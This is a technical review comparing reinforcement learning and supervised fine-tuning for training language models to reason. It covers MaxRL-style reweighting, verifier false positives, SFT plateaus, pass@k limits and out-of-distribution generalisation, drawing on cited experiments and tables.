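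Raising the weight of rare successes also adds noise. With a pass rate of 0.01 and 100 samples per group, 58% of the groups with any correct response have exactly one, and MaxRL gives that response the full weight of the prompt. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies this trade-off with a family of weights p^−γ on ∇p, where γ = 0 gives RL and γ = 1 gives likelihood. Values above 1 favour hard prompts more than likelihood does. With γ = 2, a group with one success in 100 gets about 50 times the weight it has under MaxRL. Zheng shows that the best γ depends on the evaluation metric, on how readily each prompt's pass rate responds to training and on the noise, so there is no general reason to expect γ = 1 to be optimal.

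Sampling more responses to hard prompts also changes the weighting, without increasing the weight on any one response. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes the number of samples per prompt proportional to 1/p, up to 32, which recovers the gradient of log p except on the hardest prompts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy from 55.3% to 57.3% and pass@128 from 81.4% to 83.5%. Taking 32 samples for every prompt gave 57.0% and 80.3%. The pass@128 comparison favours the new method, because Yang and colleagues chose its checkpoint partly by pass@128 and chose the others by pass@1.

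### Being correct and matching a demonstration

The "likelihood" in MaxRL is p(x), the total probability of all correct responses. SFT on a demonstration maximises the probability of that one response, which can be far smaller. In the four-answer example, a model that always answers B maximises log p but gives a demonstration of A zero probability. Davis and Recht add that the average of log p is a maximum-likelihood objective in the usual statistical sense only if each prompt has a single correct answer.

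The two likelihoods come closer together when the demonstration is a short final answer and the model may reason freely before giving it. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. The model writes its reasoning z, and the reward is the log-probability it then gives the reference answer a*. If a* is the only correct answer, the success rate is the average of π(a*|x,z) over the model's reasoning. By Jensen's inequality, the average reward is never above the log of this success rate. For example, suppose one line of reasoning gives a* a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and the model uses them equally often. The success rate is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69, while the average reward is −0.92.

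On mathematics problems with checkable answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the log-probability reward did as well as a binary one or slightly better. They also tried rewarding the probability itself. That worked on short answers, but training made no progress on long ones, such as proofs, because the probability of reproducing the whole reference was practically zero. The log-probability reward still worked on long answers, but only about as well as SFT, and the model nearly stopped writing out its reasoning.

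### What wrong answers add

ReST-EM and the simplest form of MaxRL ignore wrong responses, while GRPO lowers their probability. On-policy, a baseline leaves REINFORCE's expected gradient unchanged, because the contributions of correct and wrong samples to the average of ∇ log π cancel:

p × E[∇ log π | correct] + (1 − p) × E[∇ log π | wrong] = 0

On average, then, pushing the model away from wrong responses moves it in the same direction as pushing it towards correct ones. The practical version of MaxRL uses wrong responses to reduce noise by subtracting the average gradient of all N samples. It also skips prompts with no correct sample. Together, these two steps remove the last term of the truncated series, leaving N − 1 terms.

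The cancellation fails once the samples are out of date. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* studies a model trained for a long time on one batch of its earlier responses, with a reward of +1 for correct and −1 for wrong. Lowering the probability of a wrong response always improves the objective, and log π has no lower limit, so the objective can grow without limit. Fresh sampling would prevent this, because a response that the model has stopped producing would drop out of the data. In an old batch the response stays, and training keeps lowering its probability. Llama 3 8B improved at first on GSM8K under this procedure, then collapsed into mostly unusable output.

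The paper's remedy, TOPR, applies the ordinary SFT update to correct responses and multiplies the update for each wrong response by that response's importance weight, capped at 1. If a wrong response has become a tenth as likely since it was sampled, its update is scaled down to a tenth. On GSM8K, training on correct responses alone was stable but scored substantially lower than TOPR. SFT on correct responses can in principle reach full accuracy on the training prompts, so TOPR's advantage must come from how models learn from limited data or how they generalise.

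Off-policy, baselines also take on the new role of changing the effective share of correct responses in the dataset. Subtracting a baseline c from rewards of +1 and −1 gives correct responses a weight of 1 − c and wrong ones a weight of 1 + c. If half the responses are correct, a baseline of 0.8 has the same effect as a dataset in which only 10% are. TOPR performed best with an effective share of 10% to 20%, whether the real share was 10% or 50%. Sampling 64 responses to each problem, keeping only the first correct one and filling the rest of the dataset with wrong ones helped further. Over several rounds, this brought GSM8K accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling.

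### One loss for every stage of training

If RL is likelihood training on the model's own correct responses, a developer can use the same loss for pretraining, SFT and RL and change only the data. Song and colleagues built such a system in October 2026. It mixes ordinary text with fresh rollouts in the same batches. Text tokens have a weight of 1, correct rollouts 1 divided by the observed pass rate, and wrong rollouts 0.

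They first trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch, using 20 billion tokens of general text, 510 million tokens of worked reasoning puzzles, and RL on new puzzles. "Staged" models went through these stages in order. "Unified" models saw some worked puzzles during pretraining and, in many runs, more of them during RL. The best unified model was more accurate than the best staged one, including on puzzles larger than any in training. The unified models also kept their performance on general text, while the staged models lost some of theirs. At intermediate compute budgets, though, staged models were more accurate on puzzles of the sizes used in training.

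In a second experiment, Song and colleagues used RL to train a 0.76-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with up to 5% of the tokens coming from web text, code and other general material. Mathematical accuracy barely changed and coding accuracy fell. But after all the models went through the same RL on coding, those trained on a mixture had higher coding accuracy than the staged model.

Staged and unified runs both used MaxRL, so these results concern the order and mixture of the data, not whether a single loss is better than two. Song and colleagues tested that in another comparison, where they normalised the text loss and the RL loss separately and added them with a fixed coefficient. The single loss did best on the basic puzzles and on the largest unseen ones, while the two-loss version often did better on the larger puzzles used in RL.

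### Verifier errors

Giving more weight to rare successes is risky if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong responses. If it accepts 1% of them, then about 1% of accepted responses are wrong when the model is right half the time, and about half are wrong when the model is right 1% of the time. On a prompt the model can never solve, every accepted response is wrong, but the observed pass rate is still 1%. REINFORCE gives this prompt about 2% of the weight it gives a prompt the model solves half the time, while MaxRL with 100 samples gives it 63%.

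Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics, where a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. They had human experts check responses that an automatic verifier had accepted. When it took two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected response, the experts judged 28% of the accepted ones to be false positives. This rose to 35% when it took three or four attempts and to 49% when it took five to eight. Language-model judges caught far fewer, at most 24% in the hardest group. Rao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of accepted and rejected responses. Taking 16 samples per prompt instead of 2 tripled the number of pairs, but average accuracy fell from 21.7% to 20.7%.

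Other experiments suggest that RL tolerates moderate error rates. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), GRPO's average score fell from 48.4 to 46.8 when the verifier wrongly accepted 10% of incorrect responses, and to 47.8 when it wrongly rejected 10% of correct ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports peak scores on programming tasks of 0.892 with error rates of 5% in both directions, 0.869 with 30% and 0.781 with 50%. At 50% the verdicts are random, so 0.781 is roughly what training achieves with no information about correctness. These are mostly single runs, and the peak scores don't show any later decline.

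Injected errors are random, but real ones tend to recur on the same task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two programming benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A model can learn such a solution and be rewarded for it every time. Yet when the paper compared training on a faulty set of tests with training on a stricter one, the final pass rate was only 0.20 percentage points higher with the stricter tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The harm could be larger under MaxRL, which would give an accepted wrong solution to a hard task a large weight from the first time the model found it. REINFORCE would still give it very little weight at that point.

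## Where supervised fine-tuning stops improving

Researchers say SFT has reached a ceiling when accuracy levels off despite more demonstrations, when a student model fails to outperform the teacher model that wrote the demonstrations, or when RL raises a score that SFT had stopped raising. A loose lower bound on the RL objective does not imply any of these results. Each could come from the training objective, the quality of the demonstrations, the range of solutions they cover or the length of training, and experiments have only partly separated these causes.

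### Adding more demonstrations

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on up to 20,000 correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with eight or more attempts at each, and sorted the problems by difficulty. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Training solutions | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) | All |
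|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |

Accuracy on the hard problems stays near 50% between 5,000 and about 114,000 solutions. A public model that started from the same checkpoint and trained on about 114,000 solutions scored 47.9%, and another trained on about a million scored 64.6%. The sampling error is up to five points, so the scores between 5,000 and 114,000 solutions are indistinguishable. The series does not show that accuracy stops improving at about 65%, where Sun and colleagues describe a plateau, because that is the score with the most data. The zeros in the hardest group arise partly because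 Sun and colleagues put a problem there if the models they had surveyed almost never solved it.

Solving the hard problems requires getting several consecutive steps right. Sun and colleagues split one of these problems into four sub-questions and gave them to a model trained on 1,000 R1 solutions. The model answered each of the first three correctly at least 87.5% of the time and the fourth 37.5% of the time. The product of the four rates is 33%, close to the 37.5% of attempts in which it solved the whole problem. On this problem, the model seems to have lacked reliability more than any particular skill.

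Data quality matters. Of two public models trained on solutions to the same 1,000 questions, the one trained on Gemini's solutions scored 35.8% and the one trained on R1's scored 56.3%. Qin and Springenberg use the Gemini-trained model as the SFT baseline in their comparison, but with its originally published score of 56.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that single sampling runs inflate some published scores.

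The effect of training length is harder to isolate because every model made five passes over its data. With batches of 32, the model with 100 solutions received about 16 updates and the one with 20,000 received about 3,100. The low score after 100 solutions may therefore come from too few updates. With the number of updates fixed, Kopiczko and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a small dataset worked better than training once on a large one. An experiment could separate the causes by varying the number of solutions and the number of updates independently, then repeating the runs with a stronger teacher. If the curve still flattened at the same level, the objective would become a more plausible cause. QwQ-32B, a model trained with RL, scored 70.8% on the hard problems, but its developers have not published how much data they used, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RL.

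### Students, teachers and RL in small models

The best-known comparison of a student with its teacher is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its developers fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without any RL. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps. The scores are old, but the comparison between the methods remains useful:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
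|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after SFT on R1's output | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The student stays below its teacher on all four tests. A student that perfectly imitates everything its teacher writes, mistakes included, has exactly the teacher's accuracy. Filtering out the wrong responses removes this limit on any training prompt that the teacher sometimes solves. In the self-training loops of Singh and colleagues and of Corrêa and colleagues, the model trained on the solutions outperformed the teacher that wrote them. So the SFT objective does not limit a student to its teacher's level.

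The gap in the table more likely comes from the student's size and the finite data. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the student. A clean test would fine-tune two copies of the checkpoint where the teacher's training began, one on all of the teacher's output and the other on only the correct part.

Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that the student models lack reliability. Four models, each trained on 1,000 of R1's geometry solutions, together solved 90% of the AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts. R1 solved the same share in eight attempts. The students' average score on a single attempt was 58.6%, compared with 78.8% for R1. The extra attempts raised the students' share, so they are not as capable as R1, but they could solve most of the problems R1 could.

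The table also contains strong evidence against the idea that SFT has a lower ceiling than RL. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 25.6 points more from R1's output than from its own RL. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) makes a similar case with only 920 examples, R1's responses to past AIME problems, and the same base model. ("Zero-RL" means RL applied directly to a base model, with no SFT first.)

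However, R1 acquired much of its reasoning through RL, so the distilled model benefits from RL done on a larger model. Training Qwen2.5-32B with SFT on correct solutions from the version trained with RL alone would isolate the effect of the objective. If the student matched that version's 47.0%, the SFT loss would not be the obstacle, and the distilled model's other 25.6 points would come from its better teacher. DeepSeek's developers did not try RL on the distilled models, though they expected it could raise scores substantially.

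### What RL adds after SFT

To investigate where RL's gains come from, Krishnamurthy and colleagues used an artificial task in which they controlled every solution the model saw during SFT. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11, with unfamiliar symbols in place of the numbers. In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and has to find the starting number.

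There are two ways to write a solution. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which is easy for evaluation problems. Backward reasoning undoes them from the end, which is easy for inversion problems. Either method can also solve the other type, but the model then has to build and solve an equation, and often makes mistakes.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solutions to problems with two to five steps. One version saw only forward solutions, another only backward ones, and a third a random mixture. All three levelled off at about 80% on new problems of the same length. They then ran RL on 1,024 problems, either of the same length or with six to nine steps. These are the accuracies on the longer problems:

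| Solutions used in SFT | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Mixed | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The coverage of the SFT data also limited what the models could learn from RL. The mixed model learned to match the method to the problem within about 40 steps of RL, and its later gains came from making fewer mistakes within each method. The single-method models improved only on the problem type that suited them, if at all, and never learned the method they lacked. In a further experiment, RL taught the model to solve chains of three to five problems only if SFT had included chains of two.

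The objective also matters, because the mixed data pair each problem with a method at random, and the policy that maximises SFT's log-probability reproduces that random choice. RL instead favours whichever method the model carries out more reliably. This is a more realistic form of the capacity problem in the two-token example, where one policy fits the data best and a different policy earns more reward.

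But SFT on the model's own correct answers would also favour the better method. Suppose the model always succeeds with the better method and succeeds 60% of the time with the other. If it chooses between them at random, its accuracy is 80%, and 62.5% of its correct answers use the better method. One round of SFT on those answers would therefore raise accuracy to 85%, even if the model carried out each method no better than before. Further rounds would continue the shift. The missing comparison is between RL and this kind of repeated SFT on the six-to-nine-step problems, with equal numbers of samples.

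### SFT scores as predictors of the score after RL

If RL depends on the range of solutions that SFT leaves available, a high SFT score may be a poor guide to the score after RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

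Two other measurements ranked the models better. These are the rank correlations with the score after RL, for models that differed in the number of SFT examples and passes:

| Measured after SFT | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out SFT loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Training length explains part of the mismatch between scores before and after RL. Kang and colleagues found that eight passes over a dataset gave a higher score after SFT than two passes did, but a lower score after RL. More SFT had the same effect with Qwen3-4B.

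In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, accuracy held up while held-out loss rose, but Kang and colleagues' results suggest that such a rise is worrying if RL will follow. The tangent bound falls as held-out loss rises, so in these runs it was also a better guide to accuracy after RL than the model's accuracy before RL.

Unlike held-out loss, pass@64 can be compared between datasets. When Kang and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed and changed the data, pass@64 had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the final score, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for pass@1. Training on the shortest solutions raised accuracy quickly during SFT but led to lower accuracy after RL than training on solutions of varied length.

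In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) later varied the loss while keeping the data fixed. They fine-tuned models on about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles, then gave them identical RL. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a loss that skips tokens the model considers unlikely gave the best score after SFT. After RL, the model trained with that loss scored worst, below the one trained with ordinary SFT. Li and colleagues had nearly doubled a mathematics score with this kind of loss. Pass@k at large k did not always predict how the losses ranked after RL either, so Kang and colleagues' recommendation may not extend to changes in the loss.

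Zhang and colleagues' own method, PEAR, weights each token by how plausible the rest of the training solution is for the model:

G_t = γ^{T−t} × Π_{j>t} π_θ(y_j|x, y_{<j}) / π_ref(y_j|x, y_{<j})

where T is the length of the solution and γ is 0.999. If the model would rarely continue as the teacher did after token t, that token gets little weight. The reasoning is that RL will train the model on its own continuations, so a first step that leads somewhere the model never goes is of little use. After RL, PEAR raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 35% to 41% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 39% to 43% for Qwen3-4B-Base.

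PEAR's largest gain, from 14% to 39%, is harder to interpret. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which according to *DeepSeek-R1* scores 28.9% on AIME 2024 and 83.9% on MATH-500 without further training. Zhang and colleagues measured 1% on AIME 2024 and 36% on MATH-500 after ordinary SFT and RL, and 14% and 72% with PEAR. Different evaluation settings may account for some of the drop, but the new SFT data seem to have damaged the model, and much of PEAR's advantage here may come from limiting that damage.

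SFT can still be useful before RL. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B-Base on a second collection of puzzles, it reached 15.0% with RL alone and 53.3% when ordinary SFT came first. SFT helps most when the model rarely solves the task at first, because RL then has few successes to reinforce.

RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for coverage in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*. They had Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct solve about 7,100 grade-school problems in up to 64 ways each, following heuristics such as working backwards or splitting the problem into parts. They then fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, without a stronger teacher. Before RL, the model trained on up to 64 solutions per problem averaged 11.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 13.0% for a model trained with STaR. After RL, the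 models trained on more varied solutions outperformed the STaR model on all six. Their pass@64 was also 2.3 to 6.6 points higher than that of a model trained with RL alone.

Extra data alone could have produced this gain, so RRV and colleagues also ran a comparison with the total number of training solutions fixed. Training on several approaches to each problem helped more than training on a single approach to more problems. This comparison separates the effect of coverage from that of quantity, and a similar one with 20,000 R1 solutions would be a good test of the plateau that Sun and colleagues found.

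### Whether RL exceeds the base model's pass@k

RL also has a reported ceiling. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models were more accurate with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, however, stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested.

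Pass@1 can rise while pass@128 falls if RL makes frequent successes more frequent and rare ones rarer. Suppose RL raises the pass rate on one problem from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers it on another from 0.02 to 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.45. Pass@128 stays near 1 on the first problem but falls from 0.92 to 0.12 on the second, so the average falls from 0.96 to 0.56. At the start of training, eight samples of the second problem would include a correct answer only 15% of the time, so RL has little chance to counter the side effects of training on the first problem.

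Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more efficient at reaching solutions the base model can already produce, and adds no new ones. Their comparison of which problems each model solves supports this for the models they tested. Their analysis of perplexity, which measures how predictable a response's tokens are on average, is weaker evidence. On two AIME problems, the RL model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own likelier ones. But the base model may still never write a solution whose tokens are predictable on average, because the small uncertainties multiply over a long response.

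*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* attributes the loss of diversity in RLVR (RL with a verifier) to the length of training and the choice of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the same problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, its pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64% of the training weight was on problems that the model already solved at least seven times out of eight.

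The paper then updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. These updates can only make wrong answers less likely, yet pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Changing which problems RL trained on was enough to reverse the decline on those benchmarks, so RL does not inevitably lower pass@k.

The paper also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although the model lost more problems than it gained. Chance accounts for some of these changes. A model with a pass rate of 0.002 on a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and it could then succeed at least once in the next 256 attempts without having learned anything. Sampling the base model another 256 times on each problem would show how many of the gains are real.

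Other replies from 2026 set conditions on when the decline occurs:

- *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the base model must overtake if RL's losses reach a group of hard problems that the base model covers finely, and that it need not otherwise. The theorem would reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with ProRL, a 2025 project that reported lasting gains from prolonged RL.
- *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RL helps when the model's most common answer is right, and does harm when the right answer is present but less common. The exact gradient for one prompt does not have this property, since in the four-answer example RL raised the pass rate even though the likeliest answer was wrong. The harm must therefore come from small samples, from training on other prompts or from details of the algorithm.

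*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions the distinction between improving old skills and gaining new ones. Consider a problem with ten steps, where the model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and its pass@256 is 22%. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time. None of the steps is new to the model, but it can now often solve a problem that it would usually have failed to solve even once in 256 attempts.

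*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changes the distribution of the model's final output but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. RL could still produce a large gain on long problems, because a change in the output distribution can raise the success rate of every step.

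## Experiments in which reinforcement learning generalises better

Most of the experiments so far tested models on the kind of problem they had trained on. The claim that RL generalises better concerns out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks, which differ from the training tasks in some defined way. The best-known evidence is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model on two tasks, then tested it with the rules or the images changed.

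### A card game and a navigation task

In GeneralPoints, a card game that Chu and colleagues designed, the model receives four cards and must write an equation that equals 24 and uses each card's number exactly once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the out-of-distribution test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one face card. The prompt always includes the rule. One version presents the cards as text and another as an image. The image version also has a visual test, in which the model trains on black suits and is tested on red ones.

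The other task, V-IRL, uses real street views. The model follows written directions that mention landmarks, and at each step it chooses to turn, move forward or stop. During training it names turns by compass direction, such as "northeast", while the out-of-distribution test requires relative directions, such as "slightly left". The visual test takes a model trained on routes in New York and has it navigate 18 routes in nine cities.

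Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images. They first trained it with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL. The SFT data paired each prompt with one expert answer. In RL, the model could try again after a mistake, with its earlier answers and the verifier's feedback added to the prompt. It had up to five attempts in the card game and two in the navigation task.

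They compared the methods at equal estimated compute. For a model with N parameters, training on a token takes about 6N operations and processing a token during sampling takes about 2N. They estimated that RL on the card game processes six tokens in sampling for every token it trains on, so RL needs 6N + 6 × 2N = 18N operations per training token. At equal compute, SFT therefore trains on three times as many tokens as RL.

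These are the OOD results in per cent:

| Test | Start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new rule | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game in pictures, new rule | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new directions (accuracy per step) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation in pictures, new directions (accuracy per step) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game in pictures, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
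| Navigation in pictures, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the sizes of these changes are easy to misread. The last row covers only 18 routes, and the model went from 3 successes to 2 with SFT and to 14 with RL. For navigation with new directions, one repeated error could produce most of SFT's fall to 1.3%. The example routes begin with a turn and an episode ends after two failed attempts, so a model that answers "east" instead of "left" would fail at the turn and never reach the steps where "forward" is correct. Although RL improved accuracy per step, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes in the picture version.

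Chu and colleagues report that SFT kept up with RL on the training rules except in the picture version of the card game. They tried ten more SFT runs on that version, with different learning rates and parts of the model frozen, and none showed a rising trend beyond a 30% success rate.

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as a model's ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples, but their main experiments measure accuracy under a changed rule. A model can fail that test without copying anything, by applying the old rule to new cards. Every training prompt stated the same rule, so a model that ignored the statement would not do worse on either training objective.

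### Retries, rewards and the initial SFT

Part of RL's gain in the card game depends on retries. A hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, and the SFT examples contained no retries. When Chu and colleagues varied the maximum number of attempts while keeping compute equal, RL raised OOD accuracy by 0.5 points with one attempt, 3.0 with five and 6.0 with ten. So RL taught the model more about using feedback than about the new arithmetic. Retries don't explain why SFT lowered accuracy by 8.1 points.

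They also tried SFT on examples whose prompts contained earlier errors and verifier comments. OOD accuracy still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself, rather than its data, causes memorisation. This is evidence that exposure to failures doesn't fully explain RL's advantage. But the model was learning from a fixed dataset instead of its own current attempts, so the data could still be responsible.

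In the picture version, RL improved the model's recognition of the cards, while further SFT made it worse. The reward for this version also deducts 1.5 points for misreading the cards, so RL trained recognition directly, although Chu and colleagues present the improvement as a by-product of RL with an outcome-based reward. SFT's expert answers list the cards too, but Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT gave too little weight to this part because the tokens for reasoning are more frequent.

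RL needed the initial SFT. Every RL run that started directly from the base model failed, because the model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the verifier could not extract an answer. RL also struggled after too much SFT. In navigation, it could not restore OOD performance from a checkpoint whose accuracy under the new directions had fallen below 1%. The finding that RL generalises better therefore applies to RL that starts from a moderately fine-tuned model.

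### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether training on mathematics helps or harms a model's other abilities. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, using either SFT or RL. For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions and kept those with correct answers. They made one SFT dataset with Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, and another with it in non-thinking mode. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

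The table gives average scores on groups of four benchmarks, followed by some individual results:

| Test | Base model | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
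| HaluEval (detecting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0 for RL on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores average 51.0. RL still beats SFT on these tasks with the corrected average, and its advantage is much larger on non-reasoning tasks.

Some of SFT's losses probably come from the form of the answers. HaluEval asks for a judgement between two options, so guessing should score about 50%, and a score of 2.3% suggests that the model rarely answers in a form the scoring program accepts. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the model trained on thinking traces added words such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Lengthy deliberation can't be the only cause, though, because the model trained on non-thinking solutions did almost as badly on HaluEval.

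They summarise transfer with an index for each group g of benchmarks:

TI_g = 100 × (average relative gain on g) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

A gain from 10 to 15 is a relative gain of 50%. For non-reasoning tasks, the index is −41 for SFT on thinking traces, −250 for SFT on non-thinking traces and +29 for RL. The sign of the index is informative, but its size can mislead when the gain in mathematics, the denominator, is small. The non-thinking model's gain in mathematics is small, so it has the worst index for non-reasoning tasks even though it scores higher on them than the thinking model. For the same reason, its index for other reasoning tasks is +742, far above RL's.

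On other reasoning tasks, applying the formula to the published scores gives nearly the same index for both methods, about 86 for SFT on thinking traces and 84 for RL, whereas Huan and colleagues report 68.6 and 79.6. Most of each recalculated figure comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored 10.7% and all the trained models scored over 65%.

Huan and colleagues also applied the index to models that other developers had released. All nine SFT models had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. The exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, at −6.8, almost the same as the −6.7 of LIMO-32B, an SFT model of the same size. These models differ in data and starting points, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the effect of the training method.

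### Replications on other models and tasks

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, repeated the mathematics experiment with two smaller models. On five general question-answering benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.7% before training, 40.8% after SFT and 55.6% after RL. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 38.0%, 32.6% and 47.8% at the same stages. RL's largest gain was on CommonsenseQA, where it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 20.1% to 50.5%. Guessing would give 20%, since each question has five options. Qwen2.5-7B started at 77.6% on the same test. RL largely preserved this ability, leaving the score at 76.1%, while SFT cut it to 30.1%.

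*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap in vision-language models. The researchers trained models to name objects in photographs or locate them from a description. The out-of-distribution (OOD) tests included artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs. With a 3-billion-parameter model, RL averaged 58.3% on the OOD tests and SFT 56.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, RL averaged 59.5% and SFT 57.6%. SFT did about three points better on ordinary photographs.

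RL did not always preserve what the model could already do. On artistic renditions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.3% before the main training, 51.4% after RL and 49.6% after SFT. These experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. When Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, RL's lead on this test rose from 1.8 points to 18.3, so the size of the gap depended on more than the training objective.

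The ranking also reversed when Lu and colleagues moved to visual reasoning problems and used worked solutions from a large teacher model for SFT. Across six benchmarks, SFT averaged 48.5% and RL 48.1% with one model, and SFT averaged 53.9% and RL 53.1% with the other. The differences are too small to establish that SFT is better, but RL showed no advantage.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting more directly in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and tested them on the others. One SFT dataset contained responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and another contained correct responses from the model's own starting checkpoint. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general-knowledge questions, its average score on the other tasks fell by 28.9 points after SFT on the larger model's responses, 34.6 after SFT on its own responses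 and 0.3 after RL. Lowering the SFT learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models then learned less of the target task, even with more passes over the data.

For the self-generated data, Chen and colleagues kept every correct response, so the lower bound was tight at the starting model. The first steps of SFT and RL would therefore differ only because of sampling noise and GRPO's weighting of prompts. Most of the difference in forgetting must have developed later, as the model moved away from the policy that generated the dataset.

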